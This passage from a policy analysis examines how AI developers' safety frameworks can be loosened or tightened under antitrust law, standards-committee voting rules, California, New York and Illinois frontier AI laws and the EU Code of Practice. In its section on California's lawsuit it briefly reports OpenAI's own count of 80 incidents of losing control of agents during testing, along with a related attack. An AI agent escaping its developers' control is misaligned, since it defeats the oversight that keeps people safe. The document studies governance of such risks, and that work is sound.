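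The Accord gave the companies political cover in September, and Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #188* that it gave them the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. But a president cannot amend the Sherman Act by signing a pledge. Even if the Justice Department declined to sue, state attorneys general still could, as could private claimants, who can recover three times their losses. Only Congress could fully protect the companies, and it does not appear to have passed an exemption for agreements to slow AI development. The Accord's four layers concern controls and audits, not the pace of development.

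Competition law therefore hinders tightening safeguards more than loosening them. Each firm can speed up development or relax a safeguard by itself, but firms that would slow down only if their rivals did the same need an agreement, which is legally risky. They can avoid that risk by asking the government to impose the limit. Companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other, and American law generally protects joint lobbying for legislation.

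### Who would set the pace

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Each company could take that step alone, but coordination on pace would have required rivals to agree on a limit and on who could revise it.

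In the second part, on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. According to the Greek publication InfoCom, he welcomed voluntary efforts such as the Accord but argued that a single company's retreat from its commitments could endanger the public. This is the reverse of Firm F's problem, because here five firms are careful and one drops out.

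Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his five proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
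- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they could make their models more capable.

These proposals would take several decisions away from the companies. State agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. Congress would set the waiting period, and a "qualified agency" could extend it, as Freedom Bunker reports. If the agency could not also shorten the period, loosening the rule would take an act of Congress. Anthropic's own voluntary waiting period is only 14 days. It is less clear who would set the safety thresholds, which would probably matter most, and revise them as models changed. Amodei called the text "an early outline".

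Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that everything would depend on the regulator. He argued that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials with the power to stop it. He also expected the largest developers to write the rules and shut out competitors. Both dangers are real, since a regulator's aims can also differ from the public's. Amodei's plan partly guards against a regulator that is too lenient, because federal law would set only a minimum and states could go further. Mowshowitz also reads the five principles as a minimum. The plan does much less to guard against a regulator that is too strict or favours established companies.

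Others thought the plan too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw it permanently. Under a permanent ban, there would be no pace to adjust, but someone would still have to decide which systems the ban covered.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and may try to pass a bill, but Stanton expects the White House to resist.

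OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz praised an OpenAI post that argued against handing the future over to AI. A limit meant to keep people in control needs someone to decide when they have lost too much of it. If OpenAI kept that decision for itself, the limit would be another commitment its executives could rewrite.

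OpenAI has also suggested measuring the pace by perplexity, which is a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. It published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining and called on other developers to do the same, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. The measure could show whether the industry was speeding up, but it is not a limit. Someone would have to decide what rate of improvement was too fast, and all the companies would need to test their models on the same text, because perplexity depends heavily on the text being predicted. The measure could also miss progress from later stages of training.

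Google and Meta have committed to less. Common Dreams found Amodei's plan more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei wants to slow with a waiting period. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Under the Accord, the companies themselves would write those standards and revise them at their regular meetings. No voting rule is public, so a company that disliked a stricter standard could probably refuse it and remain a signatory.

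## Standards committees: delegates who vote under fixed thresholds

Formal standards bodies publish their voting rules in detail, unlike the signatories of the White House Accord. The two committees that matter most for AI are SC 42 and JTC 21. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC jointly set up in June 2021, is writing the standards that support the European Union's AI Act.

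No company has a vote in either committee. The members are national standards bodies, and a developer takes part through its employees.

### Whom a delegate represents

A developer's employee usually starts in a national "mirror" committee, which works out the country's position. The national body may then appoint the employee to an international working group, where experts write the drafts. Under the ISO/IEC directives (2026), these experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the body that appointed them. At meetings of the full committee, each national delegation represents its country. The same engineer, paid by the developer throughout, might therefore argue for her employer in the national committee, give her own views in the working group and represent her country in the full committee.

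Each country has one vote in SC 42, however many experts it sends. A multinational can therefore influence more votes by placing employees in several national committees than by filling one country's delegation with its staff. National bodies are supposed to take account of all relevant interests at home, and the directives encourage them to abstain if they can't reach a national consensus.

Outside organisations can join as liaisons, which can comment and send people to working groups but cannot vote. Liaisons must be nonprofits, so OpenAI's commercial company could not become one, though an industry association could.

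CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reported more than 300 experts from 24 countries at a May 2025 meeting of JTC 21, the European committee, backed by over 1,000 specialists in national committees. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, one member disclosed that they also lead the group that conveys Norway's views on several of the standards, and that they advise companies on complying with the Act.

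Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the development of EU standards for AI. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent. The European Commission replied that the standards bodies write the texts. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so outsiders cannot easily test the complaint. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised transparency with the Commission on 27 November.

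### From proposal to publication

The current ISO/IEC directives, which apply to SC 42, took effect on 5 October 2026, according to an ISO circular (2026). They distinguish participating members, which must vote and contribute, from observers. All national bodies may vote at the enquiry and approval stages, even if they do not belong to the committee.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on | Time for votes or comments |
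|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another entitled body proposes a standard | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, with four or five of them promising experts | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Consensus among the experts | No ballot |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | Consensus in the chair's judgement; if in doubt, a two-thirds vote of participating members can be enough | 8 to 16 weeks |
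| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | The same as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | No vote | – |

The chair cannot vote but has a say in whether the committee has reached consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets that description. Even sustained opposition does not give the objectors a veto. The chair may also skip the committee stage if the experts already agree.

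At the enquiry and approval stages, fixed voting thresholds determine whether a draft passes. Suppose 30 participating members vote on a draft, 21 for and 9 against. The draft fails even though 70% approve, because the 30% who oppose it exceed the limit on negative votes. Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Votes | Participating members in favour | All votes against | Result |
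|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members vote 21 to 9 | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| The same, but two of the nine give no technical reasons, so their votes do not count | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| The same 21 to 9, plus six votes in favour from other countries | 70% | 25% | Passes |
| Participating members vote 18 to 12, plus 20 votes in favour from other countries | 60% | 24% | Fails |

When only participating members vote, the limit on opposition is stricter than the two-thirds rule, and any eight of the 30 can block a draft. In Tsebelis's terms, each group of eight is a veto player, though no single country is. The two-thirds rule matters when many other countries vote, because it stops them from imposing a text on the members that did the work.

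### Revising or withdrawing a standard

The committee can start a revision at any time by a simple majority of the participating members who vote, or by two-thirds if the revision would widen the standard's scope. The new text must then pass the same enquiry and approval votes as a new standard, whether it loosens or tightens the requirements.

Withdrawing a standard is easier than revising it. The directives require a committee decision, for which the default threshold is a simple majority. If 60% of participating members want looser requirements, they cannot pass a looser text, but they can withdraw the standard. Members who want to keep it may therefore accept a looser text. The threat of withdrawal works only if the majority would prefer no standard to the present one. A 60% majority that wanted stricter requirements could not use this threat, because withdrawing the standard would remove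 the requirements it wanted to strengthen.

ISO/IEC also has a quicker type of document for urgent needs, the Publicly Available Specification, which requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. It may not conflict with an existing international standard, and after six years at most the committee must convert it or let it lapse. It could quickly add, for example, a test for a newly discovered danger, but it could not override an outdated standard. Formal corrections could not update such a standard either, because they are only for errors and ambiguities.

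These voting rules alone do not make revision take years. A revision with the minimum comment period and both ballots is in formal consultation for 26 weeks, or as little as 12 if the chair skips the committee stage and the enquiry leads to no technical changes. ISO/IEC cancels a project if the committee does not bring a draft to the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. In a three-year project, the ballots and comment period would take about a sixth of the time. Drafting, answering comments and negotiating would take the rest, though the need for a large majority probably prolongs the negotiations.

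### Why the European standards are late

JTC 21's drafts go through similar stages, the Enquiry and the Formal Vote. CEN/TC 278, another CEN committee, explains in *How we work* that CEN weights votes by population. CENELEC's *Voting Policy* provides for two counts on standards that the Commission has requested, one for all members and one for a narrower group. CEN-CENELEC (2023) introduced the double count so that national bodies from the European Economic Area decide on these standards and members from elsewhere, such as the United Kingdom, cannot determine the result.

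The Commission attends as an observer without a vote, but it decides whether an approved standard has its intended legal effect. If it cites the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators presume that companies following it comply with the matching parts of the Act. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements, but it may not rewrite the technical content.

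The European Commission requested the AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. In 2025 it replaced the request with one based on the final text, covering "high-risk" systems such as AI used in hiring or border control. The standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April of that year that they would not be ready until 2026. A presentation to the Council of the EU projected the first of them for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, while the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026.

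The standards organisations then tried to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025, their technical boards stopped registering new proposals outside the Commission's request until the Enquiries on the requested standards were over, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October, CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a draft that passed its Enquiry would skip the Formal Vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

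MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved opposed the move. The law firm CMS wrote that committee members had warned of damage to consensus and "serious unintended consequences". CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and noted that the Enquiry remained open to all national members.

That answer addresses the lost vote better than it addresses the drafting group. National bodies can still reject a draft at the Enquiry, but for the six drafts, the working groups went from writing the text to commenting on it. Skipping the Formal Vote also means that comments made during the Enquiry must wait for the standard's next version. A country that likes most of a draft but finds a serious flaw must either vote against the whole text or accept the flaw until then. This gives the drafting group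 some of the power of Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter, especially if companies would otherwise face the new rules without a standard to follow.

The EU later removed much of that pressure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules so that standards and guidance would be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. CEN-CENELEC had justified the shortcuts by the urgency of the work, so the postponement weakened the case for them. By early December 2026, the Commission did not seem to have cited any of the AI standards in the *Official Journal*.

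Several things probably caused the delay:

- **Late instructions.** The committee began with a request that predated the final law and received the revised request in the year the standards were due.
- **Technical difficulty.** The Council presentation described the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. The Commission's own research centre, the JRC, had warned that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time.
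- **Staffing.** Many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.
- **Consensus.** The Commission had asked for small firms and civil society groups to take part as well as large companies, and agreement among more people takes longer.

Failed ballots do not explain the missed deadline. In October 2025, two months after the deadline, six drafts were still not ready for the Enquiry and CEN-CENELEC was only about to begin the Enquiry on its quality management standard, so none of these drafts had reached a vote. The Formal Vote is also short compared with the delay of more than a year, if the equivalent six-week ISO/IEC ballot is a guide.

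The thresholds may still have slowed the drafting indirectly. Experts who know a text will need broad support have a reason to settle disputes early, and this bargaining would look much like technical disagreement in the minutes. The European Ombudsman has noted concerns that the public cannot see JTC 21's minutes.

### Do companies revise faster?

In a 2023 online discussion, Holden Karnofsky, an early supporter of company safety frameworks, said that industry-wide standards often take years to revise, while individual companies' policies often change faster. He was defending the idea that the first frameworks were only a first version.

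His remark about speed has held up fairly well. ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how organisations manage their AI systems, came out in December 2023 and still appears to be in its first edition. In the same three years, Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. Other developers have been slower, and OpenAI has replaced its framework only once.

The standard could remain unchanged for much longer. The directives allow a first edition at most five years before a review, which would put the review of ISO/IEC 42001 at the end of 2028. If the committee waited until then and used its full 36 months, the revision would not reach its final ballot until the end of 2031. The committee could also confirm the existing text for up to 12 years. But it can start a revision at any time, so the length of the interval depends on what members want as well as on the rules. JTC 21 plans to start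 on the next version of its standards immediately after publishing the first.

Faster revision has not reliably produced stronger commitments, since Anthropic's revisions both loosened and tightened its policy. Comparing standards with company frameworks is also uneven, because a standard sets requirements for many firms, while a framework states one firm's own promise. When a standard changes, every company that follows it may have to retrain staff and pay for new audits, so stability is part of its value. ISO/IEC 42001 also deals mainly with management procedures, which go out of date more slowly than a list of dangerous capabilities. It lets each organisation set its own objectives for AI, so a developer could presumably drop a pledge to pause and still meet the standard.

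## California, New York and the European Union: laws that attach conditions to a change

Standards are voluntary, but some governments now require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required this since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

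### What California requires of a change

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers ten matters, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its security for model weights and how it updates the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

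The act does not require advance notice or set a standard for the justification. A developer could satisfy the rule by truthfully writing that a safeguard had become too expensive. The act does not forbid developers from loosening their commitments or let officials reject a change, and the same procedure applies when developers tighten them.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define "material modification", so the developer makes the initial decision about whether a change is material. Even a small edit can matter a good deal. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard with a footnote.

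The act also lets each company decide who approves a change. But if a framework requires board approval for amendments, executives who bypassed the board would arguably violate the framework and therefore the law. The act can thus protect an approval right that the company created, at least until the board agrees to give it up.

Directors also get information from staff as well as executives. Staff who work on the most serious risks can report dangers or breaches anonymously inside the company, which must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

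### Breaking a framework and amending it

A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with its own framework, fails to publish a change, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, though the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so one fine would seldom exceed the gain from releasing a model early. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach might cost much more.

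The law penalizes a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework but not for withdrawing one, so a developer can avoid a breach by amending the framework first. Skipping a required test, for example, may become legal as soon as an amendment removing the requirement takes effect.

It also matters which document counts as the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves a similar legal purpose. A company with two documents may be able to loosen the voluntary one without triggering the 30-day rule, so it is unclear whether California required Anthropic to justify dropping its pause pledge. The ban on misleading statements is broader, covering anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk, but a company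 that makes a promise sincerely and later withdraws it has not misled anyone.

Companies can also dispute what their frameworks mean. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disagreed with this reading and called the framework's wording ambiguous. There is no public record of California bringing a case over this, and the Midas Project could not bring one itself under the act.

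### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of California's law. The table compares their rules on framework changes, using the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table's Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

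| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| After a material change | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
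| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Ban on loosening | None | None | None |

New York requires a little more detail than California. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could therefore add reporting duties by itself, but only the legislature could remove the duties in the statute, which makes this one of the few arrangements in which requirements are easier to tighten than to loosen.

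Legislators can also loosen a law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version also left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. New York thus weakened its law before any developer had to obey it. Congress could also weaken California's act, which does not apply where federal law overrides it.

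Illinois went further than the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, the first state law to require independent safety audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

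The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the 30-day rule, so it must determine whether the developer published and justified its material changes. The auditor also sees unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. All three states let developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. If a developer weakened a rule in a redacted passage, the public would see only that something was missing, but an auditor could compare the old and new wording.

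The audit report must describe any material deviations from the law and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. But the auditor cannot block a change, and an unwise loosening of safety commitments would pass the audit if the company published it on time.

### What the European code adds

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

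Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory must keep its framework up to date and in line with the state of the art. It must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Such grounds could include a serious incident or safeguards that have become much less effective. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

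The signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to an update within five business days of confirming it. Each company describes in its framework how it decides that an update is confirmed. The public may learn less than it does in California, because a signatory needs to publish only a summary of its framework and updates, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

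The chapter also covers the management body, which is roughly the board and the top executives. A signatory should make a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, while executives are responsible for managing it. But the code does not require directors to approve changes to the framework, so a company can comply while its executives decide, as OpenAI's do.

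Unlike the American laws, the European rules limit how far a company can loosen its framework. If a looser framework left systemic risks at an unacceptable level, the signatory would break the code, and probably the AI Act, however well it explained the change. The limit is imprecise because signatories define their own risk tiers and the state of the art depends partly on what other developers do.

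The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. By early December 2026 the Commission did not seem to have announced a fine over any developer's framework.

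### Changing the code or leaving it

Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Under the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates revisions, particularly when new standards appear. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives judged the first version adequate and would presumably assess any revised version too.

Signatories can give their views on a revision to the code through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, but they have no vote. Because signing is voluntary, a company that disliked a stricter code could presumably decline to follow it.

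A company that leaves the code must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that its measures are adequate, as Meta has to. The Commission has warned companies outside the code to expect more requests for information, and it takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines. A developer that left to loosen its safeguards would therefore draw the regulator's attention to the change.

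### One loosening on a dated timeline

A hypothetical developer has signed the European code and is large enough to be covered by all three state laws. It has promised to test whether its models can help with biological weapons after every major round of training, and now wants to test them only before release. Its board approves and confirms the change on Monday 6 March 2028, by which time the Illinois framework duty will have begun. The timeline assumes that none of the rules has changed by then and that the developer uses all the time it is allowed.

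| Day | Date | What happens | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 March 2028 | The board approves the change | Nothing, because nobody has to tell them |
| 1 | 7 March | The looser rule takes effect | Respond if an employee reports a danger or a breach |
| 7 | 13 March | The AI Office must have the full text and changelog | The AI Office can ask questions, and the Commission can evaluate the model |
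| 21 | 27 March | The developer releases a model and publishes a transparency report | Readers may notice that some tests are missing |
| 30 | 5 April | The new text and justification are due in all three states | Anyone can object, and attorneys general can sue if the documents are late or misleading |
| 331 | 31 January 2029 | The Illinois auditor delivers a report | Nothing yet |
| 361 | 2 March 2029 | A summary and a redacted copy of the report are due | Anyone can see whether the auditor found a breach |

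The release date and the audit report date are invented, but the laws set the deadlines that follow from them. The 30-day period might instead begin when the change takes effect, which would move that deadline to 6 April.

The public has no right to object before the change takes effect and might not see the new rule until 29 days afterwards. California and Illinois protect employees who assess severe risks if they reasonably believe they are reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. These employees may therefore be able to warn an attorney general on the first day, but an employee who only thinks the change is unwise has less protection.

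Only the European Commission has a specific power to act on the ground that the looser rule is too dangerous, even if the developer has met every deadline. It could require more testing or restrict the model, but it could not restore the old text, and it would probably need months to gather evidence. The attorneys general of California and New York can penalise a late notice, a misleading statement or a breach of the framework, but these laws do not let them reverse a properly published change.

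The developer also takes a legal risk if it waits until day 30 to publish the change. Until then, the framework on its website still includes the old tests, so California could argue that skipping one is a violation. Anthropic avoids this problem by publishing new versions on or before the day they take effect.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has not yet tested the 30-day rule in court. Its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice, but neither Associated Press nor CBS News mentions SB 53 in its account of the case.

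The suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, not an amendment to its framework. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October. The figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing and is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

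The older laws have an advantage over SB 53 because the state has asked for injunctions under them, which could force OpenAI to change its practices. SB 53 provides only for a penalty when a developer breaks its framework. The financial penalties under the older laws may be smaller than under SB 53. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000, but a different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. No court has ruled on either claim, and there is no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

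### Does disclosure deter loosening?

So far, there is only limited evidence that having to defend a change in public makes a company hesitate to loosen a commitment, as supporters of disclosure expect. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 and when xAI removed its numerical limits in June. Anthropic defended its decision and went ahead, though it soon clarified passages that readers had found unclear, so disclosure may improve changes even when it does not prevent them. Disclosure may also have deterred executives from proposing other changes, but outsiders cannot count these.

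Disclosure duties could do more to prevent developers from loosening their commitments without saying so. In April 2025, OpenAI's changelog did not mention that directors would no longer receive monthly reports. If a developer left out a similar change today, and the change was material to the framework it had published under SB 53, California's attorney general could ask why it gave no justification. Someone would still have to compare the old and new texts to find the change.

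Critics worry that these laws discourage companies from promising more than they must. The American laws penalise a developer for breaking its framework but set almost no minimum for the commitments it must contain. A developer that promises to test a model every three months risks a penalty if it misses the deadline, a risk it could avoid almost entirely by promising only "appropriate" testing. Each stricter commitment therefore adds a legal risk that the developer can remove by loosening the framework again.

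Some of the evidence fits this worry. xAI's June revision made its promises vaguer, and both Anthropic and OpenAI separated their legal frameworks from their voluntary ones. But Google's framework was already vague before SB 53, and Google and Meta made their frameworks mostly stricter in April 2026, after the law took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, as the Daily Herald reported, even though it would subject their frameworks to an annual audit. They may have preferred similar rules in every state, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard.

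The laws probably affect how precise companies' promises are more than how many subjects they cover. A developer can add manipulation or loss of control to its framework at little legal risk if it promises only to assess them. Committing to a number or a deadline is riskier, but outsiders need such specifics to check whether the company has kept its word. The Illinois audit will not solve this, because an auditor cannot find a breach of a promise that is too vague to break. Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to state specific tests and limits, while letting companies choose stricter ones.
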